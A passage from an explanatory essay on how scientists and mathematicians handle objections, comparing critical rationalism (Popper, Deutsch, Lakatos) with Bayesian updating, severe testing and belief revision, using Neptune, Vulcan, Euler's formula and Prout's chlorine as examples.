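3. people could easily adapt it to account for anything.

The atmospheric theory of childbed fever had the first fault, since it didn't explain why the two clinics' death rates differed. Semmelweis's theory appeared to have the second, because it conflicted with what physicians thought they knew about disease, but it was largely right. Deutsch allows for this because he holds that an explanation's quality, unlike its truth, depends on what else people know at the time. A good explanation can be false, and may even contain less truth than a bad one.

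*Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) illustrates the third fault with an example from Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*. In a Greek myth, the goddess Demeter causes the seasons because of a contract that marries her daughter to Hades. Any other god and any other contract would explain the seasons just as well. If the Greeks had learned that Australia is warm while Greece is cold, they could have changed the story so that Demeter drives the warmth away from wherever she is. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so when the northern half leans away from the Sun, the southern half must lean towards it. If Australia also had winter in January, nobody could save this explanation by changing one of its details. Deutsch calls such explanations "hard to vary".

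He also distinguishes a *problematic* theory from a *refuted* one. A theory becomes problematic when people find an apparent flaw in it, by argument or by experiment. It is refuted, tentatively, only when it is no longer a good explanation and a rival is a good explanation of at least the same things. So an experiment can't refute a theory that has no good rival, and can only give people a reason to look for one. Denying the theory doesn't provide a rival, because "gravity is not due to the curvature of spacetime" doesn't explain why anything falls.

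Physicists already work with problematic theories. General relativity and quantum theory contradict each other, so at least one of them is false. But no rival explains everything that either of them explains, and physicists rightly still expect both to predict experimental results. On this view, the most valuable experiment is a crucial test, which requires two good explanations of the same thing. Ideally, every possible result would rule out exactly one of them.

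Suppose one theory implies that a device will always display the digit 1, while a rival implies only that it will display some digit. The device displays 1 a thousand times. The rival has made no false prediction, but Deutsch counts it as refuted because it can't explain why the other digits never appear, and the first theory can.自 "Coincidence" would not be an adequate explanation, because it could account for any result. A critic could reply that Deutsch has reintroduced the idea of evidential support under another name, since the thousand results leave the first theory better off. Deutsch would say that the results have only created a problem for its rival. It is hard to see why this difference matters when the contest is between two theories.

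Deutsch doesn't claim that his criteria are precise. Scientists may disagree about whether an explanation is easy to adapt, and he expects them to pursue different research when they do. That seems fine when there is plenty of time. His requirement of a rival is less convincing for ideas other than the explanatory theories he had in mind. If a spring flood would carry away the piers of a bridge, the design has failed, even if no engineer can think of a better one. After silencing the priest's bell in Vienna made no difference to the deaths, the hospital could stop suspecting the bell without knowing the real cause.

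### Two missing planets

A theory's defenders can always change a background assumption, and often they should. By the 1840s the planet Uranus was plainly not following the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. Some wondered whether Newton's law might fail at great distances. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in England kept the law and questioned the list of known planets. Working independently, each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off its course. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, pointed a telescope where Le Verrier had told him to look and found Neptune within one degree of the spot. (Le Verrier's orbit for it was about a fifth too large, so even this conjecture was partly wrong.)

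Le Verrier protected Newton's theory from an objection by making a claim that astronomers could test. A planet heavy enough to disturb Uranus would be visible through a telescope, and he said where to look. If he had instead suggested that some undetectable influence acts on Uranus and on nothing else, he would have removed the discrepancy just as well but given Galle nothing to look for. That change would have been *ad hoc*, meaning that it protects an idea from one objection and adds nothing else that anyone could test or criticise. Buchholz and Raidl describe a similar standard from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who worked with Popper in London. Lakatos accepted an added assumption if it gave the theory more testable content, and rejected it if it only reinterpreted words to remove the contradiction.

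In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same approach again, proposing an unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slowly from one orbit to the next, and the pull of the known planets could not account for all of the shift. The unexplained part was only 38 seconds of arc per century by his reckoning and 43 by later ones (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). A French country doctor soon reported that he had watched a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier believed him, and the planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, during eclipses and at the times when it should have crossed the Sun. A few reported sightings, but nobody could confirm them.

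The conjecture that Vulcan existed was no more ad hoc than the conjecture that Neptune did. Astronomers could work out from either one where to look, and nobody in 1859 could have known from the form of the argument that one would fail. So to call a change ad hoc is to say that it blocks further criticism, and a change that allows criticism may still be false. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This change did not block criticism, even though he had picked the number to fit Mercury, because the new law also had consequences for the Moon. Within about ten years, better calculations of the Moon's motion ruled it out.

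Newton's theory therefore had a known fault for more than half a century. In Deutsch's terms it was problematic but not refuted, because nobody had a good rival theory. In 1915 Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity implies the missing 43 seconds, without adjusting anything to fit them. The error in predicting Mercury's orbit was in Newton's theory itself, rather than in the background assumptions as it had been with Uranus.

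### A formula and its counterexamples

In mathematics a proof sets out the steps from assumptions to conclusion, so it should be easier to find out which step an objection applies to. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, illustrated this with a long dispute about polyhedra (solids with flat faces). He wrote it as a conversation between a teacher and pupils, and put the real history in the footnotes. Lakatos read an early version aloud in Popper's London seminar in 1959.

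The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750 that if V is the number of a solid's corners, E the number of its edges and F the number of its faces, then V − E + F = 2. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6. The formula also works for pyramids and prisms, so it was natural to guess that it holds for all polyhedra. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy offered a proof in 1811:

1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Only a face has gone, so if the total is now 1, it was 2 before. (For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.)
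2. Draw diagonals across the faces until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. (The cube now has 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.)
3. Take the triangles away one at a time. Each removal costs either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one corner. The total never changes. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the total was 1 all along.

One of the pupils attacks the third step. If he takes a triangle out of the middle of the flattened cube, he removes a face but no edges or corners. So the step is false as it stands, although the cube still obeys the formula. Lakatos calls this a *local* counterexample because it refutes a step of the proof, while a *global* counterexample refutes the conjecture itself.

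The teacher repairs the step by removing only triangles on the boundary. The pupil then finds an order of removing boundary triangles in which the eighth removal splits the cube's network into two separate triangles, and the total jumps to 2. So the teacher now claims only that some suitable order exists. That claim is correct for the polyhedra the proof concerns, but according to Lakatos nobody proved it until 1941. The repair was still the right response, because narrowing the theorem to solids for which the original step was true would have limited it to the tetrahedron, the pyramid with four triangular faces.

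Global counterexamples are more serious. The table gives several from the dialogue, with the step of the proof that breaks down for each.

| Solid | V − E + F | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | Stretching flat |
| Two tetrahedra that share an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Stretching flat |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Stretching flat |
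| Large cube with a small cube on top | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | Drawing diagonals |
| Cylinder | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | None of those listed |

The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier noticed the first of these around 1812 in a friend's mineral collection, where some clear crystals had an opaque crystal inside them. In the dialogue, one pupil wants to surrender. He says that one counterexample refutes a conjecture as well as ten do, so the class should scrap the conjecture and try something completely different. He is right that the formula doesn't hold for all polyhedra. But surrender also discards the proof, and doesn't explain why the formula works for so many solids.

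Another pupil redefines the terms, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. He says that a polyhedron is a surface, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other. When the class produces the joined tetrahedra, he adds that exactly two faces must meet at each edge. When they produce the picture frame, he requires that through any point in space there be at least one plane that cuts the solid in a single polygon. The French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières actually proposed this in 1890. An exasperated classmate suggests defining a polyhedron as a solid for which V − E + F = 2. That change is clearly ad hoc, because no solid could count against the formula afterwards. Some nineteenth-century mathematicians came close to making it. Ludwig Schläfli, for example, rejected a star-shaped solid as not genuine because the formula failed for it.

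A more honest pupil lists the exceptions. He says the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, and he adds "multiple structure" to the list when the teacher reminds him of the joined tetrahedra. But he can never know that the list is complete, and it omits the small cube on top of the large one. So he restricts the formula to convex polyhedra, those with no dents, holes or hollows, which he thinks are safe. This excludes too much, because the formula also holds for some polyhedra that are not convex, such as an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2). He also chose convexity without asking what the proof needs.

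The teacher asks where the proof goes wrong. The picture frame won't stretch flat after a face is removed, because a rubber one would inflate into a ring, not a ball. So he makes the first step a condition. The formula holds for *simple* polyhedra, those that do stretch flat once a face is removed. This condition also excludes the hollow cube and the joined tetrahedra, although he was thinking about the frame.

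The two stacked cubes refute the improved version. They would inflate into a ball, but the total is 3. This time the second step fails. The upper face of the large cube is a ring around the base of the small one, and a single line drawn across a ring adds an edge but doesn't divide the ring into two faces. The listing pupil thinks the theorem should be restricted to solids with triangular faces, which would exclude the ordinary cube. The teacher gives a more exact condition, that any diagonal across a face must divide it in two. The theorem now covers simple polyhedra whose faces all meet that condition, and the class has learned something about why the formula holds.

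The next counterexample is a cylinder, which has a top, a bottom and a curved side, two circular edges and no corners. The total is 1, so the theorem is false, yet every step on the list seems to hold. If the bottom is removed, the rest stretches flat. The step that says every diagonal cuts a face in two holds trivially, because a face without corners has no diagonals. A pupil who had mocked monster-barring now protests that nobody takes a cylinder for a polyhedron, which is a fair objection, since its side isn't flat. But the proof did rely on an unstated assumption that diagonals can cut every face into triangles. Lakatos calls this a hidden lemma, a lemma being a smaller claim that a proof depends on. He advises stating it openly and adding it to the theorem as a condition.

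Any condition that excludes the cylinder would rescue the theorem, even "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges", which one pupil offers as a joke. A good repair has to come from the step of the proof that failed, but this condition has nothing to do with the proof and would also exclude the cube.

A hidden lemma is an assumption that mathematicians make without noticing, as the OPERA researchers did when they assumed their cable was firmly attached. Writing out a proof or an experiment step by step makes it easier to find where an objection applies, but it doesn't remove the Duhem–Quine problem, because people leave out the assumptions they haven't noticed.

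Real mathematicians were much slower than these pupils. August Crelle's textbook of 1826–27 claimed to prove the formula for all polyhedra, more than ten years after Lhuilier had published his exceptions. In 1832 Friedrich Hessel rediscovered them, learned that Lhuilier had been first, and published anyway because recent authors were still ignoring them. Others kept the proof and the exceptions side by side without comparing them. According to Lakatos, in 1847 the German mathematician Philipp Ludwig von Seidel became the first to state the rule of tracing a counterexample back to the faulty step in a proof. So for decades correct objections to the formula had very little effect, because hardly anyone used them to examine the proof.

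How much credit the method deserves is open to dispute. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a blog post, argues that the formula turned out to mark off an important class of solids, those whose surface can deform into a sphere, and that mathematicians were right to change their concepts to suit. It objects that Lakatos credited such changes to his own method. That is a fair worry about his history, which he tidied up into a lesson, but it doesn't affect the lesson's logic, which anyone can check on paper.

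The counterexamples were still useful after the dispute ended. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) lists this as part of the method, in which mathematicians turn counterexamples into new examples and new fields open up. If the faces have no holes, a connected closed surface with g tunnels has a total of 2 − 2g. This more general rule covers both the cube, which has no tunnels and a total of 2, and the former counterexample, the picture frame, which has one tunnel and a total of 0.

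### Why some objections help more than others

The simplest objection to OPERA's result was that relativity had passed every test so far. The objectors were right that something had gone wrong, but their objection didn't help anyone find the loose cable. An objection is more useful if it identifies the faulty step, because people can then repair that step and keep the rest. "The stacked cubes give 3" and "A line across a ring-shaped face doesn't cut it in two" both refute the theorem, but the second also shows which condition to add. The step has to be identified exactly, though. The pupil who pointed out the ring-shaped face thought the faulty assumption was that all faces are triangular, so his condition would have excluded every solid with square faces.

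It also helps if an objection covers a whole class of variants, because an objection to one version of an idea can be answered with a slightly different version. If astronomers failed to see Vulcan on a particular day, its defenders could alter the orbit. Eclipse photographs in the early 1900s were harder to get around, because they ruled out any single body large enough to have Vulcan's supposed effect on Mercury. In 2011, the physicists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow raised an objection of this kind to the claim that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. They calculated that neutrinos moving at the reported speed would lose energy on the way by producing other particles, so few of the most energetic ones should have reached Italy, yet the detectors there recorded them. This counted against a wide range of theories with faster-than-light neutrinos, including ones that nobody had yet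 proposed. But it relied on assumptions about energy and momentum that a strange enough theory might drop, and it didn't identify the actual mistake, which others still had to find.

People must also be able to check the objection itself. Lakatos's teacher tells a pupil who merely dislikes the third step that "suspicion is not criticism," and the pupil then produces his jigsaw triangle as a counterexample. Suspicion can still help. Another pupil doubted the first step, so he looked for a solid that wouldn't stretch flat and found the picture frame. Until he found it, nobody could tell whether his doubt was justified.

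Even the picture frame has to be checked before it counts as a counterexample. If it has no mitre lines at its corners, the front and back are each a single ring-shaped face, and the count is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, as the formula requires. Someone who counted this way could sincerely deny that the frame is a counterexample. The two sides can settle this by examining the faces, because the ring-shaped faces break the second step of the proof, the tunnel breaks the first, and in this solid the two errors happen to cancel.

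A testable objection can be worth making even if it turns out to be wrong. The objection about OPERA's long pulses was wrong, but CERN tested it within two months, and physicists could then rule out the pulses and look for the fault elsewhere.

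## How does this differ from updating probabilities?

Critical rationalists either keep an idea or reject it, and they don't try to measure how strongly anyone should believe it. Many other philosophers, and a good many statisticians, think that belief comes in degrees and that evidence should move it up or down. They write a degree of belief, or *credence*, as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). People call them Bayesians after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman who worked on probability. For a hypothesis h and some evidence e, Bayes' rule is:

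P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(h) is the *prior*, a person's credence in h before learning e. P(e | h) is how probable e would be if h were true, and P(e) is how probable e was overall. P(h | e) is the *posterior*, the credence she should have in h after learning e. The dispute is about whether people should assign credences to theories at all, since the rule itself follows from the definition of conditional probability.

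For a Bayesian, an objection is evidence that would be less probable if the idea were true than if it were false. Suppose the bridge engineer is 80% confident that her piers will stand, which is odds of 4 to 1. Then a survey finds soft mud in the riverbed. If surveys find such mud at one in ten sites where piers like hers stand, and at four in ten sites where they fall, the finding divides her odds by four. She should now be 50% confident, so the survey has lowered her confidence without refuting her design.

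Objections that consist only of argument are harder to describe as probability updates. Someone whose credences obey the laws of probability already gives credence 1 to every logical truth. She would have known from the start that Euler's formula fails for a small cube on top of a large one, so a pupil who pointed this out could not change her mind. Real people aren't certain of every logical truth, and some Bayesians have tried to relax this requirement, but the standard theory can't account for much of the criticism in Lakatos's classroom.

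Old evidence causes a related difficulty. Astronomers had known about the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein accounted for it in 1915. The probability of the evidence, P(e), was therefore practically 1, and putting 1 into Bayes' rule leaves P(h | e) equal to P(h), as if explaining the shift gave Einstein's theory no support. Bayesians can reply by asking how strongly astronomers would have expected the shift if nobody had yet measured it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls answering that question "no mean feat" in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996).

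### Dividing the blame for a bad result

Bayes' rule seems most useful for the Duhem–Quine problem, where logic alone can't determine whether to blame a theory or a background assumption when a prediction fails. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach illustrated this in 1989 with a case from chemistry. In 1815 William Prout suggested that hydrogen was the building block of the other elements, so their atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. But chemists had measured chlorine at 35.83. Prout and his ally Thomson blamed the measurement and adjusted the figure to 36.

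Let h be Prout's hypothesis and a the assumption that the measurements were accurate enough to give the exact weight. As Critical Rationalism's *The Duhem Problem* (2018) recounts, Howson and Urbach gave the chemists a prior of 0.9 for h and 0.6 for a. Assume that the two are independent. If both are true, a reading of 35.83 is impossible. Let its probability be 0.02 if h is true and a is false, and 0.01 if h is false, whether or not a is true. (A slightly faulty measurement of a true 36 is more likely to give 35.83 than a measurement of a weight that could have been anything.) There are then four possibilities:

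| Possibility | Prior | Probability of the reading | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h and a both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h true, a false | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 | 0.878 |
| h false, a true | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.073 |
| h and a both false | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.049 |

The products add up to 0.0082, which is P(e), and dividing each product by it gives the posterior. Credence in Prout's hypothesis falls from 0.9 to 0.878, while credence in the measurements falls from 0.6 to 0.073. We could deduce only that h and a were not both true. The calculation shows that a is much more likely to be false, which makes Prout's refusal to give in look reasonable rather than stubborn.

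Where the blame falls depends on the priors, though. Howson and Urbach pointed out that with a prior of 0.7 for h, the posteriors are 0.65 for h and 0.21 for a, so the measurements still get more of the blame. But a chemist who gives h only 0.5 and trusts the measurements at 0.9 ends up with 0.17 for h and 0.75 for a. She blames Prout's hypothesis instead, even though she and Prout both follow Bayes' rule. Such chemists probably existed, since Critical Rationalism notes that those on the Continent had always been sceptical of Prout.

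Prout turned out to be wrong. Natural chlorine is a mixture of lighter and heavier atoms that weigh, on average, about 35.2 times as much as hydrogen. The figure of 35.83 was therefore wrong too, so the last row of the table, which got a posterior of 5%, was the true one. The arithmetic was still correct, because people can reasonably be confident of something false. But the chemists still had to find out what was wrong with their measurements, and they couldn't learn that from the calculation.

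Howson and Urbach followed Jon Dorling, who in 1979 worked through a similar case about the Moon. Newton's theory, together with the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter, gave a prediction that conflicted with the Moon's observed acceleration. Dorling started from the same priors, 0.9 for the theory and 0.6 for the assumption. The probability of the assumption fell to 0.003, while that of the theory fell only slightly, to a little under 0.9. He also found that the theory's probability would have risen to 0.996 if the observation had agreed with the prediction, as astronomers had believed for a time because of a calculation error. A theory could therefore fail many times in this way, succeed only occasionally, and still gain credence on average.

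Dorling didn't want this to permit people to ignore objections, though it seems to. He thought it rational to disregard a failed prediction only if the theory's credence was well above a half and no plausible rival could readily explain the result. His second condition is close to Deutsch's view that a theory without a good rival is problematic but not refuted, although the two men started from opposing positions.

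Mayo argues that none of this solves Duhem's problem. She compares Dorling's calculation to a homework exercise in which the student knows the answer and has to find probabilities that produce it. Swapping the probabilities of the theory and the assumption puts the blame on the theory instead. Duhem's problem of locating the error then becomes the problem of deciding whose probabilities are right. A Bayesian can reply that further evidence will lead people with different priors to agree. It often will, but then the further evidence settles the matter, and Prout and his critics could have weighed chlorine again without consulting their credences.

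### Content against probability

Popper's own quarrel with the Bayesians was about what scientists want from a theory. He thought they want *content*, meaning that the theory should rule out a great deal, and that more content makes a theory less probable. Compare two claims:

- Chlorine washing protects women in Vienna.
- Chlorine washing protects women in Vienna and everywhere else.

The claim about everywhere implies the claim about Vienna, so it can't be more probable. But it is far more useful and can be tested in many more places. Someone who wanted only high probability would do best to say very little. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) cites Popper's conclusion that scientists don't try to make their theories highly probable, because they want them to have a lot of content.

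Popper offered *corroboration* in place of probability, an account of how severely people have tested a theory and how well it has stood up. A theory with little content can't earn much corroboration, because the tests it passes are easy. Popper also thought a universal law has a prior probability of zero. *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) explains that no evidence could then raise the law's probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

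Bayesians have fair answers to both points. The mathematics allows them to give a law a very small positive prior instead of zero. They can also value content as much as Popper did, by first asking which theories would be worth having and then which of those the evidence makes most probable. The two claims about chlorine show that probability can't be the only aim of science, but few Bayesians would deny that.

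Deutsch makes a related argument using quantum theory and general relativity. Physicists trust the predictions of each, although the two theories can't both be true. A Bayesian would assign high credence to the predictions, or to the claim that the theories are approximately true. That is sensible, but then the probability of each theory itself plays little part in how physicists use it.

Popper had a further argument, which he thought "shattering". If two theories both imply the evidence, P(e | h) is 1 for each. Bayes' rule then divides both priors by the same P(e), so the ratio between the theories' probabilities stays the same. The Vienna physician's two theories, that chlorine will keep protecting women and that it turns poisonous in 1849, both imply the same records for the years before 1849. Collecting more of those records can't make one theory more probable relative to the other.

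*Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) claims that this argument proves probabilistic induction impossible, which goes too far. The argument shows only that evidence implied by both theories can't change their relative probability, so any preference between them has to come from the priors. A Bayesian gives the theory with the unexplained switch a tiny prior, while a critical rationalist rejects it as a bad explanation. Both are making a judgement about nature that goes beyond the records, and neither has given Salmon the reason he wanted for letting that judgement guide action.

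(Popper's chosen example was odd. According to Martin and colleagues, he said that the evidence available in 1917 fitted Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's equally well, but by then Einstein had accounted for Mercury's orbit and Newton's theory could not.)

### The Popper–Miller theorem

Popper and Miller made a stronger claim in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (*Nature*, 1983), that evidence never gives inductive support to anything, even by the Bayesians' own mathematics. In their proof, the support that evidence e gives to a hypothesis h is the change in the probability of h, s(h, e) = P(h | e) − P(h).

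1. The hypothesis h is equivalent to two claims taken together, "h or e" and "h or not-e". At least one of these is bound to be true, so P(h) = P(h or e) + P(h or not-e) − 1. The same equation holds for the probabilities given e. Subtracting one equation from the other gives s(h, e) = s(h or e, e) + s(h or not-e, e).
2. The evidence implies "h or e", so learning e raises the probability of that claim to 1. Its support is 1 − P(h or e), which is never negative.
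3. Once e is known, "h or not-e" is true exactly when h is, so its probability is P(h | e). Beforehand it was 1 − P(e)(1 − P(h | e)), because the claim is false only if e is true and h is false. Its support is the difference, −(1 − P(e))(1 − P(h | e)), which is never positive.

Popper and Miller take "h or not-e" to be the part of h that goes beyond the evidence, since "h or e" follows from the evidence by deduction. Induction would have to support the part that goes beyond the evidence, but the evidence lowers the probability of that part, except in extreme cases where it has no effect. They conclude that when evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis, the whole increase comes from deduction.

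Let h be "it will rain tomorrow" and e be "the barometer falls tonight", and suppose that a fall raises the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.6. *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability* (Eells, 1988) gives figures for an abstract example. With those figures, "rain or a fall" goes from 0.7 to 1, a gain of 0.3, and "rain or no fall" goes from 0.8 to 0.6, a loss of 0.2. The loss occurs because "rain or no fall" means "if the barometer falls, it will rain". Before tonight, that claim could have come true without rain, if the barometer did not fall. Once the barometer has fallen, the claim can come true only if it rains.

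Nobody has found a mistake in the algebra. The main reply is that "h or not-e" isn't all of h that goes beyond e. For example, a falling barometer supports the forecast "it will rain tomorrow", which goes beyond the reading. Neither "rain or no fall" nor "rain or a fall" implies by itself that it will rain. Only the two together imply the forecast, so it is missing from the part that Popper and Miller count as inductive. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* identifies this as the weak point and reports that philosophers have almost uniformly rejected Popper and Miller's definition because of it. Popper and Miller granted these facts and challenged their critics to define the excess content better. The challenge is fair, but an argument against all inductive support needs a definition that its opponents have reason to accept.

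Eells disputes the other half of the reading, that support for "h or e" is purely deductive. In his version of the example, rain starts at a probability of 0.7 and the barometer's fall lowers it to 0.6. "Rain or a fall" now goes from 0.9 to 1, a gain of 0.1 instead of 0.3. The logical relations between rain and barometer are unchanged, so logic alone can't determine the size of the gain. I suspect most readers who follow the algebra will side with the critics here; the theorem is true, but it is a weaker objection than its inventors hoped.

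### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

The term P(e) poses a more serious difficulty for Bayesians. To calculate it, a person has to know how probable the evidence would be if her hypothesis were false, and it could be false in countless ways. In Prout's case, "not-h" included the possibility that chlorine is a mixture of atoms of different weights, which no chemist of 1815 had in mind. The figure of 0.01 was therefore partly a guess about what unknown theories would predict. Philosophers call "none of the theories we have considered" the *catchall* hypothesis. Abner Shimony advised people to give it a fairly large share of their credence, but Dorling gave it only 0.1.

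Leaving out the possibility that none of the listed explanations is true does harm. Suppose a doctor in Vienna had divided his credence among three explanations of the deaths: 0.5 for the atmosphere, 0.3 for overcrowding and 0.2 for the priest's bell. When silencing the bell made no difference, he would have had to divide its 0.2 proportionally between the other two, raising the atmosphere to 0.625 and overcrowding to 0.375. He would have become more confident that the atmosphere was killing the women, although he had learned nothing in favour of that explanation and the real cause wasn't on his list.

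The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that someone who learns only by Bayes' rule has to give the truth some probability before she can discover it. If the truth is not among her options, her credence tends to concentrate on whichever option gives the data the highest probability on average. That option may be nearly right about the things she cares about, or badly wrong. If two options do equally well on this measure, her credence can swing between them forever. Adding a catchall option doesn't easily fix this, because nobody knows what probability it gives to the data, and the probability she chooses can substantially change the posteriors of the other options.

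Critical rationalists avoid the doctor's mistake, since rejecting one explanation doesn't oblige them to think better of another. But they have no recipe for finding the missing explanation either, and Popper never claimed to have one. A sensible Bayesian who keeps getting surprising results will also stop and look for new hypotheses. But Bayes' rule doesn't determine when she should do this, or how much credence she should move from the old hypotheses to a new one.

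### Severe tests

Mayo uses probabilities to describe how likely a test is to catch a mistake, and doesn't assign them to theories. A claim passes a *severe* test if it survives a check that would very probably have exposed a particular error had the error been there. Suppose a chemist checks a sample of chlorine for impurities and finds none. If her method would have detected a troublesome impurity 95 times in 100, she has good grounds for thinking the sample is pure enough. If it would have detected one only 5 times in 100, the same result gives her almost no reason to think so.

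The idea is close to Popper's, but Mayo thinks that surviving a severe test gives people positive grounds for a claim, which Miller denies is possible. She also reaches a different verdict from Dorling's on the Moon. Dorling's prior of 0.6 meant that astronomers had only modest evidence that friction from the tides was negligible. In Mayo's terms, that assumption hadn't passed a severe test, so astronomers weren't entitled to blame Newton's theory for the failed prediction. They weren't yet entitled to blame the tides either, even though Dorling's calculation lowered the assumption's probability to 0.003. They first had to test severely whether the tides were responsible.

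This seems to match what good experimenters do. When the OPERA team's neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light, physicists had reason to suspect the equipment, but they could blame a cable only after someone had found it loose and measured the delay. A person who follows Mayo's advice responds to an objection by asking what check would have revealed the alleged fault, and whether anyone has done it.

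But severity can leave out important information about how common impurity is. Suppose 95 of every 100 samples from a supplier are impure, and the chemist's method misses 5% of the impure ones but never calls a pure one impure. Out of 100 samples, about five impure ones and all five pure ones will pass, so a sample that passes her severe test has only about an even chance of being pure. Mayo objects to letting prior opinions influence how evidence is judged, but a Bayesian would rightly use the supplier's record, which isn't an opinion.

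Martin and colleagues have tried to combine the two approaches. They score each hypothesis by how well it fits the data, and a true hypothesis scores 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Someone who rejects hypotheses with such scores therefore knows how often she risks rejecting a true one, provided that her model of the experiment is sound. They point out that Popper's approach needs a guarantee of this kind for anyone to trust its refutations, though Popper would probably have asked whether the model itself had been tested.

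### Which beliefs to give up

Logicians have studied the same predicament without using probabilities at all. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what people now call the AGM theory of belief revision, after their initials. It treats belief as all or nothing. A person's beliefs form a set K, which includes everything that follows from them, and she can change it in three ways:

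- *Expansion*: she adds a new belief p, along with whatever follows from it and K.
- *Contraction*: she gives up p, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it.
- *Revision*: she accepts p and keeps her beliefs consistent, by first giving up not-p (if she believes it) and then adding p.

The theory sets conditions on how a person can rationally revise her beliefs, K, when she accepts a new belief, p. The revised beliefs must include p, and they must be consistent unless p contradicts itself. If p doesn't conflict with K, she adds it and gives up nothing. Two ways of stating the same p must lead to the same revision. The idea behind these conditions is that she shouldn't give up more than she has to.

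Suppose a chemist believes both Prout's hypothesis and the assumption about the measurements, and then reads that chlorine was measured at 35.83. Giving up either belief removes the contradiction, and the conditions allow either. Her choice depends on *entrenchment*, a ranking of her beliefs by how reluctant she is to give them up. If Prout's hypothesis ranks higher, she gives up the assumption about the measurements, as Prout did. If the two rank equally, she gives up both, though she may still believe that one of them is true. The ranking has to follow certain rules. One is that she can't rank a belief above something it implies, just as she can't consider it more probable. But the rules don't determine which of two independent beliefs should rank higher, so she has to supply the ranking herself, much as a Bayesian has to supply her priors.

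A critical rationalist would object to the condition that people must always accept the new belief. Under that condition, a physicist whose new belief was "these neutrinos outran light" would have had to give up relativity because of a loose cable. She could have avoided this by accepting only "the clock showed an early arrival", and later logicians have also developed versions of AGM that let people reject the new belief. Keeping losses small is also a doubtful aim when a problem requires a new idea. Mathematicians who redefined "polyhedron" to exclude each awkward solid would have given up very little, but they would also have learned very little. An astronomer who gave up Newton's law because of Mercury would have had consistent beliefs but no theory of gravity, since AGM covers what to remove and not what to invent in its place.

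### Bayesians who test their models

Gelman and Shalizi think that good Bayesian statisticians both update credences and look for refutations, and that philosophers have misunderstood what the updating is for. In their view, a statistician starts with a model, which consists of her priors and her assumptions about how the data arise. She uses Bayes' rule to fit the model to the data. Then she simulates many data sets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. If only three of a thousand simulated surveys show differences between states as large as those in the real survey, the model fails to account for something.

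Their main example is about American elections. Gelman and his co-workers wanted to know how income affects voting in each state. Their first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. When they plotted the model's curves against the survey results, the two didn't match. So they let the effect of income vary by state, and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election they added ethnic groups to the model, but it failed again, so they expanded it further. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

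Another study examined what happens when American states redraw their electoral districts. The usual model assumed that redrawing would shift the outcome towards one party by a constant amount. A graph showed instead that its main effect was to reduce the existing bias, whichever party that favoured. Gelman and Shalizi stress that the graph refuted the model before anyone had thought of a replacement, and that it also suggested what the replacement should look like. That fits Popper's view of learning from mistakes fairly well. It fits less well with Deutsch, who would call the first model problematic rather than refuted until somebody had a better one, though the statisticians would have done the same work whichever word they used.

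They follow Popper only in part. His rule that a false prediction refutes a theory doesn't apply directly to statistical models, because a model can make a result very improbable without ruling it out. They are also certain from the start that their models are false, as all models of society are, so a test that showed only this would be pointless. They want to learn how a model fails and whether the failure affects the conclusions they care about. For the same reason, they treat the prior as an assumption to be tested like the others, rather than as a statement of what anyone believes.

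A more traditional Bayesian would answer that if a statistician is willing to consider models outside her original list, she should add them to the list and give them priors. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody could list all the models that might be right, and that anyone who tried would get something too unwieldy to use. Their reply is convincing for social science, and the example of the doctor in Vienna suggests that it holds more widely. But they describe the best Bayesian practice, not the usual one, and they admit that theirs is a minority view. Statisticians also disagree about whether such checks are powerful enough to catch most errors. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman regards his approach as close to Mayo's and acknowledges that its philosophy is still underdeveloped.

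### One unanswered objection

So the two sides may behave almost alike in the laboratory. The difference is easier to see when an idea has much in its favour but faces one unanswered objection.

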